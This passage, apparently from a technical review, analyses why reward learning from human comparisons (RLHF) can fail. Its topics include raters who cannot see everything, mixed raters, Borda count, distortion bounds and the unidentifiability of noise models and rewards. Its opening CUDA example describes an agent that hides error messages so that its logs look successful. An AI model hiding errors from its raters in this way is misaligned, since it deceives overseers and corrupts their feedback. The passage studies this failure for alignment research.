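In the interview, Emmons described the learner's task as unbundling. The rater who values a log at 8.5 has bundled a good outcome with a probability of 90% and a bad one with a probability of 10%. Many pairs of returns fit that value, including 10 and −5. Suppose the rater considers the same two outcomes equally likely given a second log, and values that log at 2.5. The learner now has two equations for two unknowns, and the only solution is 10 and −5. If the rater instead gives the outcomes the same 90% and 10% probabilities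 for the second log, it adds no information, and the learner can never separate the outcomes.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the rater's choices depend only on an average of the two returns. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 30 for success with error messages switched off and −10 for success with normal logging give the same average and the same choices. A learner that settled on the second pair would hide errors, even though it has the correct noise model, the rater's beliefs and the rater's answer to every possible question.

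In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. The states in the "stop after Python" trajectory also occur in trajectories that the rater can identify with certainty, and those trajectories determine its return. A trusting rater values the silent log 4.5 above that return. Since the learner knows that the rater assigns a 90% probability to success when the log is silent, it divides 4.5 by 0.9 and finds that a successful installation is worth 5.

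Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater and r = 1. They fitted a reward to each state using the rater's exact choice probabilities instead of a sample of answers, so the learner had the full benefit of the generous assumption. They then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. In each example, all ten training runs gave the same policy.

| Case | Truly best policy | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows B |
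| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Log errors | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Stop | Log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Default setting | Stop | Default setting |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Default setting | Verbose setting | Default setting |

Knowing B led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. But Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of the three, the second CUDA case, was luck. It has the same kind of ambiguity as the first CUDA case, and training happened to end on rewards that did no harm.

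A learner that knows B can also settle on rewards that do more harm than ignoring B would. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and look identical to the rater, and a third action is worth 1 and looks different. Standard RLHF gets this right, because the first two look like 0 and the third looks like 1. If the rater considers the first two equally likely, a learner that knows B could instead assign them returns of 5 and −5, which fit the rater's choices equally well because they average to 0. It would then choose the action it values at 5, which is actually worth 0. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among return functions that fit the choices equally well, and how it could act cautiously when it can't choose.

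No real learner would know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in it, provided that the ambiguity is zero. If the learner's version of B differs from the true one by at most ρ, measured by a matrix norm, and ρ is small enough, then the error in the inferred returns is at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns and Q depends only on B and the environment. The error in any policy's average return has the same bound, so the policy that the learner considers best falls short of the true best by at most twice that amount.

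The size of Q matters a great deal, as the NumPy example shows. If the true p_default is 90% and the learner uses 85%, it divides 4.5 by 0.85 and gets 5.3 instead of 5. If the true value is 10% and the learner uses 5%, it divides 0.5 by 0.05 and gets 10 instead of 5. The same error of five percentage points distorts the result far more when the outcome contributes little to the rater's valuation. Filan made the related point in the interview that the bound leaves unclear which misunderstandings of people's beliefs would cause which problems in practice.

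Theorem 5.4 does not cover errors in the noise model, because it assumes the learner has recovered V exactly, which requires the right link function and the right β. The assumption's generosity therefore does not strengthen the positive results, since a learner that succeeds with exact knowledge of the noise might fail without it. The learner needs the 4.5 before it can find that NumPy is worth 5, and Filan doubted that anyone could read such exact preference strengths off real choices.

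Lang and Forré later relaxed the assumption about beliefs, because they consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire trajectories. They suppose instead that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct. A trajectory's return is then the sum of its features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The rater's belief is an estimate of those strengths. The ambiguity takes much the same form as before. It disappears if the rater's estimates for different observations vary enough that the learner can write every trajectory's true features as a weighted combination of them.

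The learner also no longer needs the rater's exact belief model. It can use any model that leaves no ambiguity of its own and *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and valuations that the true one allows. Lang and Forré tentatively propose building such models from large pretrained AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the features that people care about. Their main theory still assumes that the rater's valuation of every observation is known exactly.

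## Failures that remain when every rater fits the model

In the CUDA example, RLHF fails because the agent hides errors from the rater. RLHF can also fail when every rater sees everything and errs exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, with a β that the learner knows. If the raters value different things, the learner can pick an option that is worse for them on average than another. When each rater gives only one anonymous answer, more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

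### A crowd of Boltzmann-rational raters

Developers usually pool many raters' answers and fit one reward to them, as if a single person had given them all. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of different Bradley–Terry raters does not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose all raters are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Half of them give A, B and C returns of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The first half picks A over B 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so the pooled share is 69%. The share for B over C is also 69%. Each of these shares means odds of about 2.2 to 1, so a single Boltzmann-rational rater would pick A over C at odds of about 5 to 1, or 83% of the time. The pooled share for A over C is only 74%, so no single reward function fits all three shares. However strongly the first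 half preferred A, this share could not exceed 75%, because the indifferent raters would still pick A only half the time.

With only two options, the data contain no such inconsistency for the learner to detect. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. The table uses one set of numbers that fits this example, again with β = 1.

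| Raters | G(A) − G(B) | Picks A over B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of the crowd | 1 | 73.1% |
| 30% of the crowd | −10 | 0.005% |
| Whole crowd | −2.3 on average | 51.2% |

The inversion formula turns the pooled share of 51.2% into a gap of 0.05 in favour of A, although B is better by 2.3 on average. If the minority's gap grew from 10 to 1,000, B would be better by about 299 on average, but the pooled share would hardly change.

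This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, so a rater who already picks B almost every time can't show a stronger preference by picking it much more often. Aouad and colleagues work out the effect for raters who value responses by a weighted sum of features, when the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then an average of the raters' feature weights, up to a scale factor, with each rater counted in proportion to their average P(1 − P), where P is the probability that they pick B. A rater who picks B 50% of the time on every pair counts for 0.25, and one who picks it 99% of the time counts for about 0.01. Aouad and colleagues point out that the fit therefore gives less weight to the people who care most.

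A better fitting method would not help in the two-option case, because a different crowd can produce the same data. A crowd in which every rater prefers A by 0.047 also splits 51.2% to 48.8%. If each rater answers once and anonymously, the data cannot distinguish this crowd, for which A is better, from the original one, for which B is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the same problem arises for every link function that isn't a straight line.

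Standard RLHF uses the wrong noise model here, because it fits one Boltzmann-rational rater to a crowd that isn't Boltzmann-rational as a whole. Correcting the model doesn't remove the failure, because a learner that models the crowd as a mixture and is given each person's exact curve still can't tell the two crowds apart.

The learner has no way to connect answers from the same person. If it could ask each rater to compare every pair many times, it would recover each rater's returns and could average them. But Halpern and colleagues report that just two comparisons per rater can identify the whole mix of raters if values are again weighted sums of features and some mild conditions hold. They also mention response times as a possible source of the missing information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeated comparisons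 a learner needs from each user on each kind of task.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed. With hidden context, the learner usually lacks information that the rater has, whereas in Lang and colleagues' work the rater sees less than the learner.

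The main example in "Distributional Preference Learning" is a company's chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the distraction, while the rest gain 10. Showing the information raises utility by 1.2 on average, but four in five comparisons favour omitting it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

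No rater in this example makes a mistake. In the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, every answer is correct given the hidden context, and all the apparent noise comes from variation in that context. The model can also represent ordinary noise, as a random amount that a rater adds to each option's value before choosing. A learner that sees only pooled answers therefore can't, in general, separate error from disagreement.

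The difference is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their average value if the hidden part of the value is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, and a mild technical condition holds. Boltzmann noise can take this form, but disagreement often can't because people disagree far more about some options than others. For example, almost nobody has strong feelings about most admissions advice, but a few students badly need to hear about the grant.

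When the condition fails, the fitted reward follows a voting rule called Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count here is its average win rate against the other options. To see why, suppose the learner has unlimited data, sees every pair equally often and can give each option any score r. The penalty for a pair a and b is

−P ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − P) ln σ(r(b) − r(a)),

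where P is the share of raters who pick a. Its slope with respect to r(a) is σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P, which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum, these slopes add up to zero for each option, so

the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all b = the sum of P(a over b) over all b.

The fit therefore reproduces every option's average win rate, though not necessarily the share for any particular pair. Now add ½ to both sides, as if each option also met itself and tied. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all the options, and f is the same function for every option. Since f always rises, an option with a higher win rate must have a higher score. (If an option wins every comparison, its best score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the result still holds when a small extra penalty keeps the scores finite.)

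Among raters who share the same returns and are all Boltzmann-rational, the option with the higher return also has the higher win rate, so Borda count does no harm. With mixed raters it can overrule even a majority that is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example, in which the raters again make no errors:

| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
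| a | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Option a beats each of the others by 60% to 40% and has by far the highest average value. But b beats c by 90% to 10%, which lifts b's average win rate above a's, so RLHF picks b.

A response's win rate also depends on which responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally common types of Boltzmann-rational rater. The first type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. When the third response makes up 2% of the responses that developers sample for comparison, and the other two are equally common, the fit correctly ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second, even though the raters are the same and the data are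 unlimited in both cases.

With uniform sampling, the same example gives the wrong order at β = 1 and the right one at β = 0.5. Noisier raters produce a better ranking here because their choice probabilities stay near the middle of the logistic curve, where it is nearly straight.

A study by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives some idea of the effect outside constructed examples. It used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without labels showing which question each rater had answered. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model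 for 25%.

Aouad and colleagues simulated a panel of AI personas matched to real people. The standard fit ranked 12% of pairs differently from the panel's average preferences. Their method, which scores a reward only by how often it predicts the winner, reduced this to 8%. In theory it finds the right order when disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people are as likely to value any option a given amount above the average as the same amount below it. Neither the students in the Pell Grant example nor the 70–30 crowd satisfies that condition.

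### How much value mixed raters can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one. In their model, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and compares responses with Boltzmann noise of known β. For a given population, they divide the highest average value any policy could achieve by the average value of the policy a method learns from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always learns an optimal policy, and a distortion of 3 means that users could get only a third of the highest achievable average value.

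If each user answers only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 once β is large. The proof uses a population that looks indifferent. For example, take β = 10 and a large number of responses. About 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. With these proportions, every pair splits exactly in half. The special response has an average value of 0.048 and each of the others has 0.0095, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so a learner can do no better than guess. It will almost certainly miss, at a cost of about a factor of five.

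The minority's feelings are a hundred times as strong as the majority's, but they shift the choice probability only about twenty times as much. If the probability were linear in strength of feeling, they would shift it a hundred times as much, and the special response would win.

More answers from each user don't help a method that ignores who gave them. Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any number of comparisons per user, if the method never favours a response that loses to every other by a majority. RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback both have this property. Nash learning skips the reward and searches for a policy whose responses raters would, on average, prefer at least as often as those of any rival policy. It achieves the lower bound exactly. RLHF does worse, and its distortion is at least about β when β is large and never more than the square of the lower bound.

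Since values run from 0 to 1, β sets how often a user would choose a worthless response over a perfect one. The table converts that error rate into the bounds.

| Errors on the largest possible gap | β | No method can guarantee less than | RLHF is never worse than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 4.6 | 21.2 |

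These figures assume no limit on how far training can move the policy. Developers normally limit its drift from the starting model, and under such a limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses. To 4,999 users in 5,000, A is worth 0.1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. To the remaining user, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. C appears in comparisons 100,000 times as often as A or B, so almost every comparison involving A or B is against C, and C nearly always wins. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A beats C about 2.2 times. The user who values B always picks it over C, while the majority's slight preference for A over B has little effect because both nearly always lose to C. RLHF therefore scores B above A.

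This would not matter without a drift limit, because C has both the highest score and the highest average value. But if the starting model almost never produces C, and training can't move far enough to change that, the choice is between A and B. RLHF then picks B, with an average value of 0.0002, over A, with 0.1. Gölz and colleagues add that the distortion has no upper limit when developers don't sample the two responses in a pair independently. Nash learning keeps its distortion bound of about β/2 in all these cases.

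The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, which is roughly the case when developers sample the responses for comparison from that model.

All these bounds would be worse if users made no errors. Gölz and colleagues note, from voting theory, that Borda count would then have infinite distortion. Even the best randomised rule would have distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Boltzmann noise removes this dependence on the number of options, because a user who barely prefers a response picks it only slightly more than half the time. The assumption is therefore generous to the learner here too, though it still leaves a factor of β/2. The benefit shrinks as errors get rarer, which is why the bounds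 in the table rise.

A distortion bound describes the worst possible population, and distortion in real populations may be much lower. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the bound of Gölz and colleagues to policies that treat different groups of users differently. Their method achieves the same factor for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. At β = 4, where the theoretical factor is about 2.1, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.09 under their method and 1.27 under Nash learning. With error-free comparisons, where the theory gives no guarantee, the figures were 1.08 and 1.28. But this was an easy test, since serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12.

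### One rater and many questions

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, find this kind of failure even with a single rater who never errs, so it doesn't require disagreement between people. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed set of skills, or "circuits", each able to answer any query. Further training changes only the routing, that is, which circuit answers which query. The model has far fewer internal representations than there are possible queries, so it must route many different queries the same way. Here the queries are the voters, and each one counts as a vote for the circuit that answers it best.

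Their smallest example has three queries and a model that can't tell them apart, so it must use one circuit for all three. With numbers filled in, the values are:

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C is the best choice, though it doesn't come first on any query. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 4, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF selects A.

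Zhao and colleagues think careful reasoning often resembles C, because a model that goes back over its steps wastes effort on easy problems but does much better on hard ones. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. The test left out pairs in which only the careful answer was correct, so it shows a penalty for unnecessary checking but not which kind of answer raters would favor overall in a realistic mix of comparisons.

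Theorem 3.3 generalises the example. For any pretrained model and any learning algorithm, there is a set of values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. This holds even if the algorithm sees unlimited error-free comparisons between every pair of circuits on every query. The main condition is that queries far outnumber both the circuits and the internal representations. The proof sorts queries into groups that no routing available to the model can treat very differently, and chooses values that require a different circuit in each group.

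The loss depends on both the model's limited capacity and the use of comparisons. If the model in the example could distinguish query 3 from the others, it would use A for the first two queries and B for the third, for a total of 3, and a ranking on each query would be enough to learn this. But the theorem compares the trained model with the best model of the same capacity, which a learner that observed the values would find. Limited capacity forces a compromise between queries, and choosing the right one takes cardinal information, which even error-free comparisons don't provide. The trade-off between a medical question and a poem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* has the same structure.

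Limited capacity in the reward model is a separate problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Even when the training data include every rater's error-free choice on every pair, the fitted model can score a response below one that every rater likes less. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong.

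Exact Boltzmann noise would remove the difficulty in Theorem 3.3, because the learner could recover the gaps between circuits on each query and add them up. C trails A by 0.1 on each of the first two queries and leads by 0.5 on the third, so it is ahead by 0.3 overall. Even a fit that can't tell the queries apart would succeed if the rater had β = 1. Across the three queries, such a rater picks C over A 52% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, which gives C the highest Borda count. Theorem 3.3 is therefore evidence of how much the noise assumption helps the learner, not of a failure that persists under it.

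Theorem 3.4 allows for noise that Zhao and colleagues describe as consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have values u and u′, the rater picks the first with probability u/(u + u′), whereas RLHF normally assumes e^u/(e^u + e^(u′)). The theorem again requires queries to far outnumber circuits and representations, and it restricts values to between 0 and 1. The loss grows at least in proportion to the number of circuits, which is a stronger bound than in Theorem 3.3 even though the learner has more information. The bound is stronger because Theorem 3.3 holds even if the values for each query add up to 1, a restriction that Theorem 3.4 drops.

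Under this kind of noise, choices reveal the ratio of two values but not their difference. A rater picks 0.8 over 0.4 two thirds of the time, and 0.02 over 0.01 just as often. Suppose a model must use one circuit for two queries, and the rater favours circuit X by two to one on the first query and circuit Y by two to one on the second. If X and Y are worth 0.8 and 0.4 on the first query and 0.01 and 0.02 on the second, X is better, with a total of 0.81 against 0.42. If the large values belong to the second query instead, Y is better by the same margin. The choices are identical, so even with the exact noise model, a learner can't determine which query matters more. The usual assumption avoids this problem by making errors depend on differences in value, with the same β for every query, which puts all the differences on one scale.

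## The case that the noise model itself supplies the answer

That common scale comes from the noise model, not from the raters' answers. Lang and colleagues treat exact knowledge of the noise as a generous assumption, but critics object that this knowledge supplies the strengths of preference that the learner appears to recover. Van Roy (2025) makes the underlying point in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, without criticizing the method: to learn a reward function from choices, "we must posit a model of how choices depend on rewards".

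### One set of answers, four kinds of noise

Suppose a rater picks A over B 99.9% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. An AI system can bring about B for certain, or take a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The gamble is exactly as good as B when

p = (G(B) − G(C)) / (G(A) − G(C)).

Under logistic noise with β = 1, the gap between A and B is ln 999, or 6.91, and the gap between B and C is 0.405. The gamble therefore matches B at p = 0.405/7.31, or about 5.5%.

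The link function encodes the comparison noise, as Halpern and colleagues put it, so a different kind of noise means a different curve. If errors are normally distributed, choice rates of 99.9% and 60% imply gaps of 3.09 and 0.253. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but makes very large errors much more common. A rater with Cauchy noise can have an overwhelming preference and still choose wrongly once in a thousand comparisons, so the same 99.9% implies a far larger gap.

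The last row of the table uses the logistic curve again, but with a rater whose attention lapses on 0.2% of trials and who picks at random on those trials. Half of those random picks go to B, which accounts for every choice of B over A. When paying attention, the rater always chooses A, so the implied gap has no upper limit.

| Assumed noise | Gap A–B as a multiple of gap B–C | Chance of A at which the gamble matches B | Expected choices of C over A in 40,000 |
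| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 17 | 5.5% | 27 |
| Normal | 12 | 7.6% | 17 |
| Cauchy | 980 | 0.1% | 40 |
| Logistic, random on 0.2% of trials | No limit | 0% | 40 |

If the gamble offers a 6.5% chance of A, a learner that assumes logistic noise takes it, while one that assumes normal noise keeps B. For shares of 80% and 60%, the two curves gave nearly the same ratio of gaps, 3.4 and 3.3. They diverge near 100%, where a learner has to look for the strongest preferences.

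The learner could try to find the right curve by asking about A and C directly. In 40,000 answers, C would be chosen about 27 times under logistic noise and about 17 times under normal noise. That difference is roughly two standard deviations, so 40,000 answers is about the fewest that could distinguish the two. Distinguishing Cauchy noise from random answers this way would take several billion answers.

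Small lapses matter just as much. If the rater answers at random on 0.19% of trials instead of 0.2%, the matching chance rises from zero to 3.9%. A learner would have to know the rater's lapse rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

Even with the right curve, the estimate depends on very few answers. *ResponseRank* notes that the Bradley–Terry model identifies values, up to a constant, only if the comparisons form a strongly connected graph, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. If A never loses, no chain leads to A, and the fitted gap between A and the other options is infinite. A rater who picks A 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of picking A in all of the first 1,000 comparisons.

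The critics' claim needs a qualification. If one curve with a single β covers every pair, the learner can measure some gaps without knowing the curve's shape. Suppose it finds an option D that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C. The equal shares imply equal gaps, so D lies halfway between A and C in value, whether the noise is logistic, normal or Cauchy. Four rounds of halving would find an option one sixteenth of the way up from C to A. Comparing B with that option would show whether the matching chance is above or below 6.25%, and so whether the logistic or the normal figure is closer. This method requires suitable intermediate options and many answers.

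### When reliability differs between pairs

Raters may judge some qualities more reliably than others. Suppose A beats B on style, which raters judge with β = 1, and B beats C on the accuracy of a medical claim, which is harder to check and which they judge with β = 0.2. If A is chosen over B 80% of the time, the gap between them is 1.39. If B is chosen over C 60% of the time, the gap is 0.405/0.2, or 2.03, so the less consistent choice reflects the stronger preference. With β = 1 for both comparisons, the second gap would be only 0.405. A gamble between A and C matches B when the chance of A is 59%, compared with 23% if β is 1 for both.

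Halving no longer works either, because equal shares no longer mean equal gaps. If β can take any positive value for each pair, the answers determine only the order of the returns. Suppose we assign A, B and C any returns in the right order, such as 2, 1 and 0. If we then set β for each pair to the logarithm of the observed odds divided by the gap, the model reproduces every share exactly. Returns of 100, 1 and 0 would fit just as well. The assumption that β is the same for every pair is therefore what lets us infer the strength of a preference from the consistency of the answers.

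*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives a case where a single β looks implausible. In one pair of responses, the only difference is that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters might choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model would then treat the two improvements as equally important. The model could still distinguish them if raters overlooked the spelling mistake slightly more often than the dangerous advice. But how often people overlook a fault depends on how visible it is as well as how much they mind it, and a spelling mistake may be easier to see.

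The problem is harder to detect in real datasets. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that they typically contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which is not enough to determine a long-run share. A reward model has to estimate the share from answers about similar pairs, so its estimate also depends on raters being equally reliable about all of them.

### Errors that can fit any choices

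Economists met a version of this problem in experiments with games. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, describes players who usually but not always choose the best action. Each player adds a random error to the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The model often fitted laboratory data very well, and many economists took this as evidence for it.

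Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that the fit could prove little. They proved that in any game with finitely many players and actions, if every action has some chance of being chosen, some distribution of errors makes the players' behaviour an equilibrium. This remains true if the errors on different actions must be independent and average zero, or if they must all have the same distribution. Repeating the game any number of times doesn't change the result.

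The proof also applies to one person choosing alone. Suppose a rater chooses between two options, A, worth 0, and B, worth 1. The rater overestimates A by 1.5 on 80% of occasions and underestimates it by 6 on the other 20%. The rater overestimates B by 0.25 half the time and underestimates it by 0.25 the other half. On 80% of occasions, A seems to be worth 1.5 and B at most 1.25, so the rater picks A. On the other 20%, A seems to be worth −6, so the rater picks B. The rater therefore picks the worse option 80% of the time, although the errors about A and B are independent and each averages zero.

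Haile and colleagues contrast this result, that some noise will explain the choices whatever the utilities are, with an earlier one by the economist Steven Berry. He showed that if the distribution of errors is given, exactly one set of average utilities produces any given choice probabilities. Exact recovery therefore depends on fixing the noise. Once it is fixed, any share strictly between 0 and 100% for a single pair yields a utility gap, whether or not the rater resembles the model.

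Stronger restrictions on the errors let the model rule out some behaviour. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, a player must choose a better action at least as often as a worse one, which rules out the rater just described. Logistic errors restrict behaviour much further, though how far depends on the game. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) accept that the theory needs restrictions to make testable predictions, and they propose "regular" response functions, under which people choose better actions more often than worse ones and choose any action more often when its payoff rises. Conditions like these would let a learner infer the order of a person's preferences from their choices, but not exactly how much they prefer one option to another.

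In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) derive, without assuming a particular error distribution, inequalities that choices must satisfy, and test them on laboratory data. Experimenters set the payoffs, so they can hold them fixed and study the errors, whereas a learner in RLHF knows neither the payoffs nor the errors.

### Planners and rewards

The most general version of the criticism concerns all behaviour, not just comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.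 A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour π if

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the behaviour π and wants to infer the reward function R. But for any π and any R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The Boltzmann assumption is a choice of planner, and its success in finding R depends on that choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann list three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit every possible behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In another, the person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform and does so perfectly. In the third, the person wants to avoid those actions and fails every time. Also, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

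The table applies these ideas to a rater who picks A over B 80% of the time.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
| --- | --- |
| A more than B, by 1.39 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 |
| Neither more than the other | Picks A 80% of the time out of habit |
| To give exactly the answers they give | Perfectly, on every occasion |
| B more than A, by 1.39 | Usually picks the worse one, β = −1 |

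All four rows predict the same answers, however many questions are asked. The last row shows that "known β" includes the assumption that β is positive. Without that assumption, a learner couldn't infer even the preference order.

An AI system that acts on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted rewards to show that no cautious policy removes this danger. Whatever the system does, its shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

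### Why simplicity does not choose

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the degenerate pairs, even though wanting the opposite of everything one pursues sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward generates that behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a few instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so all three come close to the minimum. The mirror image of an ordinary explanation is also only a few instructions longer than the original.

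These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is very long, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, though for two of them the proof needs an extra assumption about what a planner can take as input.

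Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to identify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full record of behaviour includes this effect, but an endorsed explanation must also classify it as a bias and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views on what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a short rule could extract them from behaviour.

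This last step is the weakest, and they present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The intended explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a brain contains something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for its behaviour might run the planner on the reward. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that same program and would be slightly longer.

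The argument may also prove too much, because it seems to apply to physics too. Empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event would "explain" the whole history of the universe, yet physicists prefer simple laws, and this has worked very well. However, physicists can test a proposed law on events they haven't yet observed. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the person will do, so no further observation of behaviour could count against a split into planner and reward.

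These objections weaken the claim that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. They don't show that simplicity reliably favours the right pair, because that pair's margin over its mirror image is a few instructions at most and depends on the language. They also don't affect the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour.

### What would break the tie

People routinely judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data. One attempt they cite starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a systematically irrational person.

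For RLHF, some of the necessary assumptions are easy to accept. Developers ask raters to mark the better response, and a rater who tries to do so isn't choosing out of habit or deliberately picking the worse one, which is enough to make β positive. But the instruction doesn't specify the link function or make β the same for every pair, so it supports conclusions about the order of responses and leaves the sizes of the gaps between them open. One can therefore doubt exact recovery without believing that raters prefer the responses they reject.

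Asking people about their own mistakes would provide further evidence if a learner assumes the answers are honest and informed. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that these answers can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both motives explain the call, although their reward functions here are exactly opposite. But an observer who could see that Alice estimated her chances from the cards, and called because they were above 50%, would conclude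 that she wants the money. Watching her play other hands would help too, but only with assumptions about what she wants in those hands. Using her reasoning as evidence requires the observer to know what each step in it represents, which is hard for a computer program and much harder for a brain.

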